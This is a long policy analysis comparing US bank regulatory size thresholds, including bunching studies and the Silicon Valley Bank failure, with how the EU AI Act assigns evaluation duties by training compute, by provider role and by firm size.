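Like fixed weights on company loans, a leverage ratio gives banks a reason to take more risk. The effect is broader, because even a $100 government bond needs as much capital as a $100 unsecured loan. A voluntary regime may also attract riskier banks. For a bank with an average risk weight of 50%, opting in raises the tier 1 requirement from 5% of assets, the ordinary leverage minimum, to 8%. For a bank with an average weight of 95%, the requirement rises only from 7.6% to 8%.

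Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, supported issuing the proposal but wanted to know more about which banks opt in and whether some business models should be excluded, American Banker reported. The data give some grounds for his question. In the year after institutions adopted the ratio, loans as a share of their assets rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points, with no comparable rise just before or after. The regulators count this as a benefit to local borrowers, but the same pattern would appear if banks were replacing safe assets with riskier ones. Many banks opted in at the start of 2020, so the pandemic may also explain part of the change.

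The regulators cite two working papers, by Ruinan Liu and George Lu, as more direct evidence on risk. Some of this research suggests banks using the ratio moved towards higher-yielding assets and had modestly more bad loans. The effects varied between banks, and the regulators judge them small overall.

The minimum also seems to have little influence on how much capital most of these banks hold. Their median ratio in mid-2025 was 11.9%. When the requirement rose from 8% back to 9% between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022, the combined ratio of 1,337 participating institutions barely changed, from 13.39% to 13.47%. The cut to 8% is therefore unlikely to weaken the typical participant soon. Banks close to the minimum could behave differently, and the regulators acknowledge that a permanent change may have more effect than a temporary one. They calculate that participating banks could now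 add $64 billion of assets, or 8.1%, without raising more capital.

Small banks can also fail together. World Commerce Review's *Reforming EU banking regulations* notes that about 25 smaller British banks failed between 1991 and 1994 after a crash in the domestic property market. It recommends setting the leverage ratio above the risk-weighted requirement, restricting activities such as securitisation, and letting supervisors return a bank to the full rules if it takes inappropriate risks.

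At 8%, the American ratio meets the first of these conditions for nearly every bank, but it might not if the ratio were lowered further. In January 2026, Mayer Brown reported that Congress was considering a bill to open the regime to banks with up to $15 billion in assets and let regulators set the ratio between 6% and 8%. At 6%, any bank with an average risk weight above 75% would need less tier 1 capital under the simplified rule than under the ordinary well-capitalized standard.

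### Whether simpler rules shelter small banks

Lighter rules can also protect small banks from competition. An article on riskcompliance.biz by an author of an earlier Financial Stability Institute study warns against giving banks artificial reasons to stay small or simple when mergers would make the industry more efficient. If new technology favours larger banks, for example, lighter rules could keep inefficient small banks in business.

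One commenter on the American proposal made nearly the opposite complaint, that community banks would face higher capital requirements than large banks even after the cut. Both concerns can be true, because a small bank can need more capital per dollar of assets and still spend less on compliance.

The size limit gives a growing bank a more direct reason to limit its growth. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets that uses the simplified rule must weigh the profit from expanding against the cost of returning to the risk-weighted calculations. But only 28% of eligible banks above $1 billion use the simplified rule, so this limit probably restrains few of them.

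## Asset thresholds in the United States: compliance costs and banks that stay small

Banks can decline the community bank leverage ratio, but they cannot opt out of the rules that begin at other American size thresholds. At various times since 1995, banks have come under extra rules when their assets grew past $250 million, $10 billion or $100 billion. Some banks have chosen to stay small to avoid these rules.

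### Why compliance costs small banks more

Suppose complying with a new rule takes one full-time employee, who costs $100,000 a year. That is 5% of annual running costs for a bank that spends $2 million, but less than 0.2% for a bank that spends $60 million. The larger bank may need two or three employees for the work, but it is unlikely to need 30 times as many as the smaller bank.

The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) tests this reasoning with survey answers from 469 community banks about their 2014 compliance spending. It compares that spending with noninterest expense, which covers salaries and other running costs but not the interest a bank pays.

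| | Banks under $100 million in assets | Banks of $1 billion to $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance spending | $163,800 | $1.8 million |
| Share of noninterest expense | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Compliance staff alone, as a share of noninterest expense | 5.3% | 1.8% |

The larger banks spent about 11 times as much on compliance, but the percentages imply that their total running costs were about 33 times as high. A simple formula can reproduce both shares:

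compliance share = fixed cost ÷ noninterest expense + variable rate

The formula matches the two averages with a fixed cost of about $113,000 a year and a variable rate of 2.7%. With those values, about 70% of compliance spending at the smallest banks would be fixed, compared with 6% at the larger ones. Two averages are too few to test the formula, but even a modest fixed cost could explain the whole gap between them.

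The St. Louis Fed's economists found no sign that larger banks spend less because they comply less well. They checked this against confidential supervisory ratings of each bank's management, and the larger community banks had, if anything, better ratings.

Later surveys show a similar gap. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, analysed annual surveys run by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) from 2015 to 2024. Depending on the year, compliance took 11.0% to 15.5% of personnel spending in the smallest quarter of banks and 5.6% to 9.6% in the largest quarter. These figures cover only personnel spending, so they are not comparable with the St. Louis Fed's 8.7%. The largest quarter also included banks with as little as $922 million in assets in 2024, and less in earlier years.

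Siems found the same pattern in data processing, accounting and consulting, but not in legal costs. Economists at the St. Louis Fed also found that legal costs were a similar share at banks of every size. Banks may buy more of their legal work case by case, so a small bank with few disputes pays for little of it.

Both sets of figures come from the banks themselves. At a small bank, the same person may approve loans and file regulatory reports, so the bank must partly guess how much of that person's salary goes to compliance. Bankers who want lighter rules have a reason to guess high. About a tenth of banks answered the CSBS surveys each year, and those with the strongest complaints may have been the most likely to reply.

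Research using banks' accounts avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of regulation. Siems cites a 2016 study by Cyree of bank holding companies with less than $5 billion in assets. After the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed in response to the financial crisis, these companies employed more people, spent more on salaries and made fewer loans per employee. Cyree found smaller effects after two earlier laws. However, the accounts can't fully separate the act's effects from those of other changes after the crisis.

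None of these studies measured what the spending achieved. An 8.7% share could be too high if it pays mainly for paperwork, or worthwhile if it prevents bank failures and mistreatment of customers.

### How economists detect bunching

A size threshold can spare small banks these costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* notes that asset size is an objective and transparent test that leaves little room for regulatory arbitrage, but warns of "cliff" effects when a rule depends on one number. Although a bank can't easily disguise its size, it can stay under the threshold by choosing not to grow.

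If many banks do this, an unusual number of them will sit just below the threshold. Economists call this bunching and measure it by comparing two counts:

excess banks = banks just below the line − banks expected there without the rule

If 60 banks have between $240 million and $250 million in assets and economists would have expected 40 without the threshold, the excess is 20. The expected number is hard to estimate. Economists can use the distribution of bank sizes from before the threshold existed, or fit a smooth curve to the sizes of banks further from the threshold. They can also look for similar clusters at round numbers where no rule changes, in case managers just prefer round numbers.

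Bunching just below an asset threshold is better evidence of compliance costs than a survey answer, because the bank turns away profitable business to stay there. It presumably expects the rules above the threshold to cost more than the profit it loses. Bunching doesn't measure how much those rules benefit anyone else.

### Banks that stayed below $250 million

The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to lend throughout the communities they serve, including poorer neighbourhoods. Regulators consider a bank's record under the act when the bank applies to open a branch or merge. In 1995 they introduced different tests for banks above and below $250 million in assets. Small banks had a streamlined review of their lending every five years. Large banks had a fuller review every two years that also covered their investments and services, and they had to disclose where they made small-business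 loans.

Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, found significant bunching of banks just below $250 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They found none there between 1986 and 1993, and none at $150 million or $350 million, where the act's requirements did not change.

After the reform, asset growth at banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in assets in 1994 fell by 4.4 percentage points relative to other banks with less than $350 million. The gap appeared in 1995, with no sign of it in earlier years. Much of the slowdown was in lending, especially real estate and business loans.

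The act was supposed to encourage loans in low- and moderate-income areas, but the banks also became more likely to reject applications for them. Their rejection rate for these loans rose by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points compared with their other loans. Cespedes and colleagues found no evidence that other banks in the same neighbourhoods lent more to compensate.

Local businesses may have suffered too. In counties where these banks had a larger share of branches, the share of businesses with fewer than 20 employees fell slightly faster, and independent inventors obtained about 4% fewer patents. Many other things affect patents and small businesses, so these results are less certain than the slowdown in the banks' own growth. They also don't show that the act reduced lending overall. Most research has found that it increased lending, and Cespedes and colleagues did not weigh that benefit against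 the harm from avoidance.

It is unclear whether banks were avoiding a one-time cost or a continuing one. In 2005 regulators moved some banks previously classed as large into a middle category with simpler tests and an upper limit of $1 billion in assets. Cespedes and colleagues found no bunching below that limit. Banks near it had already prepared for the full tests, which suggests that the main cost was building the necessary systems. But banks that stayed below $250 million earned more on their loans, which fits a continuing cost better. An AI deployer could face both kinds of cost if it had to build an evaluation and then repeat it after every product update.

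### The $10 billion threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed several requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets. They came under a new consumer regulator, the CFPB, and had to run annual stress tests. A cap also cut the fees they could charge shops for debit-card payments to about half the previous average.

*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, examined quarterly asset figures for banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion. The share of figures below $10 billion rose from 48% in the five years or so before the Dodd-Frank Act to 77% in the five years after it. The post found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

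Banks just below the line also became less likely to cross it. Before the act, 15% of the observations between $9 billion and $10 billion came just before a bank spent at least four quarters above the threshold. After the act, 7% did. Dhasmana (2026), in *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, confirmed the bunching with a formal test, which found no significant drop in the number of banks at $10 billion between 2006 and 2009 but a clear one between 2012 and 2019.

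Researchers disagree about how banks respond as they approach the $10 billion asset threshold. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson concluded in 2018 that these banks slow their growth, while Bindal and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the threshold can encourage them to grow. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, argue that each account describes only part of a process in which banks first take in fewer new deposits to stay below the threshold, then cross it quickly by buying another bank. A bank with $15 billion in assets can spread the new compliance costs over more business than one with $10.1 billion.

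This explanation fits the fact that few banks stay below the $10 billion threshold permanently. Of 93 banks that reached at least $8 billion in assets before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. The delay may still do harm, because banks earned less on their assets while they waited and then bought larger and riskier banks than they otherwise would have. However, when Ballew and colleagues controlled for permanent differences between banks, the estimated effects stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant.

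The studies also differ on lending. Bouwman and colleagues found that banks just below the threshold charged more for syndicated loans, which several banks make together, usually to large companies. Ballew and colleagues found no change in small-business lending or in loan rates, and concluded that banks slowed the growth of their securities holdings instead. Dhasmana found that after the act, banks above the threshold charged more for government-backed loans to small firms and made those loans smaller and shorter. The studies may disagree partly because they compare different loans and different groups of banks. The evidence for the threshold's effect on borrowers is therefore much weaker than the evidence for bunching.

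Bunching at $10 billion can reflect lost card fees as well as compliance costs, because banks above that threshold face a cap on those fees. Liberty Street Economics cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that the cap cost these banks about $10 billion a year in total. A bank might stay below the threshold to protect that income even if the extra examinations and stress tests cost nothing.

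### One large step or several smaller ones

At first, the Dodd-Frank Act applied its stricter rules for large banks at $50 billion. In 2019 regulators replaced that threshold with several higher ones. The main additions at each size are:

| Total assets | Added requirements |
|---|---|
| $100 billion to $250 billion | Federal Reserve stress test every two years; new liquidity requirements |
| $250 billion to $700 billion | Annual Federal Reserve stress test; the bank's own stress test every two years; an extra leverage ratio; tighter liquidity rules |
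| $700 billion or more | The bank's own stress test every year; still tighter liquidity rules; capital must reflect unrealised gains and losses on some securities |

The largest global banks have a separate category with further capital requirements. Other characteristics, such as reliance on short-term funding, can also move a bank to a stricter category.

Spreading compliance costs across several asset thresholds should distort bank growth less than imposing them all at one. If crossing a single threshold costs $4 million a year, a bank that could earn an extra $3 million a year by growing has a reason to stay below it. If the same cost is split across four thresholds at $1 million each, the bank can cross the first and still gain. It will meet the other thresholds as it grows, but each gives it less reason to stop than the single threshold would.

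*The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang 2026), a Cleveland Fed study, examines bank sizes from 2016 to 2023. Before regulators removed the $50 billion threshold, about three-quarters of the quarterly asset figures between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. That share fell after the change, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often.

After the reform, banks bunched below the new thresholds. Those with between $80 billion and $120 billion in assets had been spread fairly evenly, but they now clustered at around $90 billion. A weaker cluster formed below $250 billion. The difference makes sense, because a bank that reaches $100 billion faces entirely new kinds of requirements, while one that reaches $250 billion mostly faces tighter versions of rules it already follows.

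These results depend on very few banks. Five banks grew past $100 billion after the reform, compared with four before it, and four passed $250 billion, compared with two. Each bank appears in the data every quarter, so one that spends three years at $95 billion counts as twelve observations. Pandemic deposits and inflation also made banks larger in the same period. The disappearance of bunching at $50 billion is more convincing because it followed the removal of a specific rule and came with a clear rise in crossings.

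Sources interpret the estimated cost of crossing the $50 billion asset threshold differently. Siedlarek and Wang report a study by Alvero, Ando and Xiao, which inferred from bunching that the Dodd-Frank rules cost a bank just above $50 billion about $4 million a year. Only about $1 million of that came from crossing $50 billion, and the rest came from rules that began at $10 billion. ICLE's *Regulatory Tripwires*, a paper critical of fixed thresholds, attributes the full $4.16 million to crossing $50 billion and puts that cost at 0.11% of profits. For both figures to be right, a $50 billion bank would need annual profits of almost $4 billion, which is implausibly high, so the $1 million estimate is more likely.

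Discouraging growth may sometimes be useful. The New York Fed researchers point out that the failure of a very large bank can endanger the whole financial system, so rules that tighten with size might act as a progressive tax on size. This argument is weak for banks with $10 billion in assets, which do not pose that danger, and weaker still at $250 million. It might also justify some restraint on growth in AI, where new laws set thresholds by computing power and revenue, but only if a developer's risk to others rises with those measures.

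### Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its rules

A threshold can also leave a risky firm under rules that are too light. Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science companies. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when the bank failed in March 2023. Most of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit, and it had invested much of the money in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value because newer ones paid more.

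On 8 March 2023 the parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. The two amounts together were about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The bank had grown under lighter rules than it would have faced a few years earlier. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold for the stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of them to apply above $100 billion. In its 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve calculated what the older rules would have meant for the bank:

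| | Rules in force | Older rules |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Not yet required | 100% required; the bank had about 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 |
| Net stable funding ratio | Not yet required | 100% required; the bank would have met it |
| Common equity, relative to risk-weighted assets | 12.1% | 10.4%, after counting unrealised losses on some securities |
| First Federal Reserve stress test | 2024 | 2020 |

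The bank would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets to meet the full liquidity ratio in February 2023. That is only about a third of what depositors withdrew on the first day. Its capital would also have stayed well above the 7% requirement, which includes the buffer. The older ratios would therefore probably not have saved the bank, which was about to lose most of its deposits.

Earlier stress tests and regular public reports might have helped more, by making managers and supervisors deal with the problem in time. The Federal Reserve also acknowledges that the bank might have limited its size or foreign business to avoid the older rules. If it had stayed smaller for that reason, the old threshold would have limited the damage by encouraging the avoidance that its critics dislike.

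The new rules also took effect slowly. The bank passed $100 billion in 2021, but the stricter liquidity rules applied to it only from July 2022, and its first Federal Reserve stress test was still a year away when it failed. Transition periods give a growing firm time to hire staff and build systems. They suit firms that grow steadily, but a firm that triples in size in two years can get into serious trouble before the requirements for its new size take effect.

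### The dispute over the lighter rules

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the 2023 review gives four causes for Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The bank's managers failed to control its risks, supervisors underestimated those risks, and supervisors did too little about the problems they found. The fourth cause was the 2019 reform, together with a less assertive approach to supervision. regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

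Others argue that supervisors already had the powers they needed. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports the view that general standards for all banks were more likely to catch the bank's problems than the special rules for large banks. There is considerable evidence for this view. The bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, which broke a rule that already applied to it. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

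One argument against the 2018 law also needs qualifying, because many banks could leave unrealised losses out of their capital before it passed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes. In its calculation, the Federal Reserve assumes that Silicon Valley Bank would have lost this option under the older rules because its foreign exposure had exceeded $10 billion since 2020.

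But weak supervision was partly a result of the thresholds. While the bank was below $100 billion, examiners gave its liquidity the limited review given to smaller banks and rated it "strong". About eight people supervised the bank then, compared with 20 after it moved into the large-bank group. The new team inherited the favourable ratings and found it hard to downgrade the bank so soon. According to the Federal Reserve, supervisors also did not want to appear to apply large-bank standards early, given what policymakers had told them.

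*Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway* (Schroeder, 2026) reported in March that Bowman, who now heads supervision at the Federal Reserve, blames Silicon Valley Bank's failure on supervisors and the bank's managers. In *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Federal Reserve justifies a new investigation on the grounds that its own staff did the first one quickly and with a limited scope. It hired a consultancy, Starling Trust Sciences, to do the new one. A letter to Bowman on the Senate Banking Committee's website objected that two official reviews, one of them by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, had already faulted the 2019 reform.

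Bowman (2026) announced the first findings on the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in September, in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, the findings were that a culture of risk aversion among supervisors and unclear responsibility for decisions contributed to the failure, and that deregulation did not cause it. Supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse, according to *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026).

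Those findings agree with much of the 2023 review, which also described supervisors as slow and too dependent on consensus. The two reviews disagree mainly over whether the lighter rules contributed to that caution. Both are politically charged, since the first appeared under a supervision chief who favoured stricter rules and Bowman commissioned the second while loosening them. *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026) reported doubts about the new investigation in June. In September, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) described the preliminary results as a reassessment of three earlier government reviews. These results are therefore a reason to look again at how supervisors made decisions, but not yet a strong reason to discard the first review's conclusion about the rules.

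## The EU AI Act: from the largest models to the firms that adapt and use them

Under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, duties depend on how much computing power was used to train a model and on what people use the finished product for, whereas the American bank thresholds depend mostly on a firm's total assets. A ten-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore face nearly the same requirements as a large company selling the same kind of software, while a much larger company whose chatbot only gives out opening hours faces very few.

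The Act calls a firm a provider if it develops a model or product, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the earlier example, the legal-software company is the provider of the research assistant and the law office is its deployer.

### Duties at each level

The Act places its heaviest evaluation duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations falls into this category unless its provider successfully contests the classification, and the European Commission can add other models. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

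Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties and do not have to look for catastrophic risks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document how it trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and show this to the Commission's AI Office on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand it.

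Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk do not have to supply either set of documents. A small firm that builds on such a model gets the weights and can run any test it likes, but it may get no evaluation results to start from.

The next level covers finished products, which the Act calls AI systems. High-risk systems include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in products such as surgical robots (European Commission's *AI Act*). Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must test it using measures and thresholds set in advance, and show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The provider also needs technical documentation, a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance. Outside assessors mainly assess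 biometric systems and products that already need outside approval.

Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they control the input data, they must make sure it suits the system's purpose. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. These duties require less than the local evaluation Reynolds describes for his law firm, because a deployer can watch for obvious faults without sampling the output or deciding how many errors are too many.

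| Firm | What it must evaluate | What it gets from upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The model's systemic risks | Nothing, because it is first in the chain |
| Provider of another general-purpose model | No set risk evaluation, but it must document its tests | Nothing |
| Firm that modifies a model slightly | Nothing, unless its product is high-risk | Documentation for the original model |
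| Firm that modifies a model heavily | Systemic risks, if the original model had them | Documentation for the original model |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The whole system, before sale and in use | Model documentation, plus whatever its suppliers agree to in writing |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | How the system works in use; for some, its effects on fundamental rights | Instructions for use |

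The legal research assistant is not high-risk when a law office uses it, though a similar tool for judges would be. So the Act does not require the software company or the law office to test how often the assistant invents cases.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of model providers only in general terms, so independent experts drafted a voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

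Signatories to the safety chapter write a framework that states which risks they would accept and how they will measure them. They test their models for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They then report the results to the AI Office. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it resembles one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

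Smaller signatories can ask the AI Office for support, and under the Act, reporting commitments should reflect a signatory's size, but the safety standard is no lower for smaller signatories. The Code probably matters more to small firms as customers than as signatories, since few of them train models on this scale. Under the transparency chapter, a company building on a signatory's model can ask the signatory for information it needs and should normally receive it within 14 days.

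Signing a code of practice has limited legal value. Providers may rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, but following one does not create a presumption that they comply, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Providers can also refuse to sign and show compliance another way. PPC Land reported in 2025 that Meta would not sign.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

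The Act does not specify when a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. In its guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, it uses a numerical test:

modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

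For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the line is at about 3.3 × 10^24. A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If the software company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of court decisions, it uses:

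6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

The threshold is almost 80,000 times higher. To reach it, the company would need about 8 trillion tokens, a third of the amount used in the original training.

The rule changes when the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. It then uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and only 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. The training would then cost roughly:

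| Modification | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The software company's fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10^19 | $90 |
| Fallback line for a model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | $70,000 |
| One-third line for a model trained with 10^25 operations | 3.3 × 10^24 | $7 million |

A specialist software company could afford $70,000. If the original model took just under 10^25 operations to train but its developer kept that figure secret, the company could become a provider after using about a hundredth of the compute that the ordinary rule allows. Small firms that modify models therefore have a reason to choose ones whose developers publish their training compute.

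A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new one has it too, and the modifier must notify the European Commission and take on all the duties of a frontier developer. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change. It expected few modifiers to cross the threshold at first, and more as they used more compute. Its *General FAQ* describes the cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional.

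A firm can also become a model's provider without changing the model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. A start-up could therefore become responsible for a model by overlooking the exclusion in the licence.

### What a compute test misses

Compute is fairly easy to measure, and ordinary fine-tuning uses so little that a small firm hardly needs to calculate it. But the Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it is a worse proxy for how fine-tuning affects a model's safety. Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, and the $90 job above could be enough to do so.

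Some changes involve no training. A company can connect a model to a payment system, let it run other software or give it new standing instructions. Each of these changes could make the product more dangerous, even though the modification compute is zero.

The guidelines imply that the original developer can foresee the effects of smaller changes and include them in its own risk assessment. This is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, since a developer can fine-tune its own model to see what an attacker might get out of it. It is less convincing for everyday faults, because the developer doesn't know which court decisions the software company will use. For changes below the threshold and outside the high-risk uses, the Act doesn't require anyone to test the fine-tuned model again.

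The test can also catch harmless changes. A company might train a model on an enormous archive of medical images and improve only its ability to interpret such images. Because the one-third rule is only indicative, the company could argue that its model has not changed significantly in the ways that matter. But it would need legal advice to make that argument, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

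### How a deployer takes on a provider's duties

For finished products, a firm's actions matter more than its compute. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer or any other firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

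A recruitment agency that buys a CV-sorting tool and offers it to clients under its own brand is in the first situation, even if it has not changed the code. A modification is substantial if it affects whether the system meets the requirements and the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment. Retraining the CV tool on the agency's own past hires could qualify.

The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the law office sets up its general-purpose assistant to score job applications. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the office has probably become a provider. Once the rules apply, it would need to test the system for accuracy and robustness, document it, set up quality management and carry out a conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the Act's requirements. A ten-lawyer office is unlikely to do that for a tool that saves a few hours a month. It would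 do better to buy a product made for hiring, whose vendor can test it once for hundreds of customers.

The original provider is no longer responsible for the changed system, but it has to help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and a provider that refuses can be fined. However, a provider owes none of this help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Vendors of general-purpose assistants have every reason to put that statement in their terms, which would leave the law office with all the duties of a provider but no right to the original provider's documents.

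Firms that build high-risk products from the start are in a stronger position, because they and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firms need to comply. This includes suppliers of general-purpose models, even open-source ones. Contracts can also pass testing demands on to small suppliers, whether or not the law requires it. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for the 2026 amendments, the European Commission promised guidelines on substantial modification and on the division of responsibilities along the chain. Small firms need these guidelines more than large ones, because they are less likely to have a lawyer who can tell them when an update counts as substantial.

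### The new dates

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities and assessment bodies to enforce them. The European Union's 2026 regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
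|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As a result, frontier developers already have to evaluate their models, while firms that sell or use high-risk products have until December 2027 at the earliest.

A system already on the market when the rules start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the provider sold the first unit, so a provider that launched a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to new customers for years without meeting the requirements. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, even if the design is faulty. AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long in practice. Systems intended for public authorities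 must comply by August 2030 in any case.

One new rule takes effect much earlier, on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies to providers of any size, however much compute they used. A small company selling an image generator based on an open-source model can hardly know whether its safeguards work without testing them, so the ban amounts to an evaluation duty for firms that the one-third rule leaves out. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material.

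### Relief for small and medium-sized firms

The Act already made some allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees. The amendments extend several of these allowances to "small mid-caps", the next size up. Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* gives their limits as 750 employees and €150 million in annual turnover.

Both groups can now describe a high-risk system on a simplified form, which outside assessors have to accept, and can keep their quality management systems in proportion to their size. Small and medium-sized firms can also meet some quality management requirements in a simpler way, which only firms with fewer than ten employees could do before. A start-up can't use this simpler way if it has a partner or linked company, which could exclude one that has sold a large stake to a bigger business.

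Smaller firms also face lower maximum fines. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms, and now for small mid-caps, it is whichever is lower. A qualifying company with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

None of this reduces the testing required. A small provider's system has to be as accurate and robust as a large provider's, and the simplified form covers the same subjects as the full one. The EU treats small banks in much the same way: they file shorter reports but must meet much the same capital requirements. This approach is easier to defend for AI, because a faulty hiring tool harms a rejected applicant just as much when its maker is small.

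Lawmakers extended relief to small mid-caps to avoid penalising firms for growing beyond the small-business limits. This raises the employee threshold from 250 to 750, but firms that grow past 750 still lose the relief. Few are likely to stop growing to keep it, since the benefit above 250 employees is mostly less paperwork and a lower maximum fine.

Deployers gain less. The AI Office will provide a questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment, and deployers can refer to a data protection assessment they have already done. All providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

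### How much the Commission expected firms to save

In its assessment of the original law, the Commission put the maximum compliance cost for a company at €10,000, according to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates what the proposed amendments would save each year:

| Change | Main assumptions | Annual saving |
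|---|---|---|
| Relief for small mid-caps | 25% off documentation and information costs of €8,000, for 1,250 firms | €2.5 million |
| Later dates for high-risk rules | Costs 34% higher if standards are not ready | €68–204 million |
| No duty to train staff | €1,000 each for 222,750 firms | €222.75 million |
| No registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | 2.5 hours at €40, for 1,485 firms | €148,500 |

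For a small mid-cap, the saving is €2,000 per high-risk system. The 25% behind it is described as conservative, but no calculation supports it. The published count of 1,250 firms also looks wrong. The Commission's staff start with 38,000 small mid-caps and assume that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that 10% of the developers make high-risk systems. Those assumptions give about 520 firms and a total saving of about €1 million. Leaving out the 41% gives a number of firms close to the published count.

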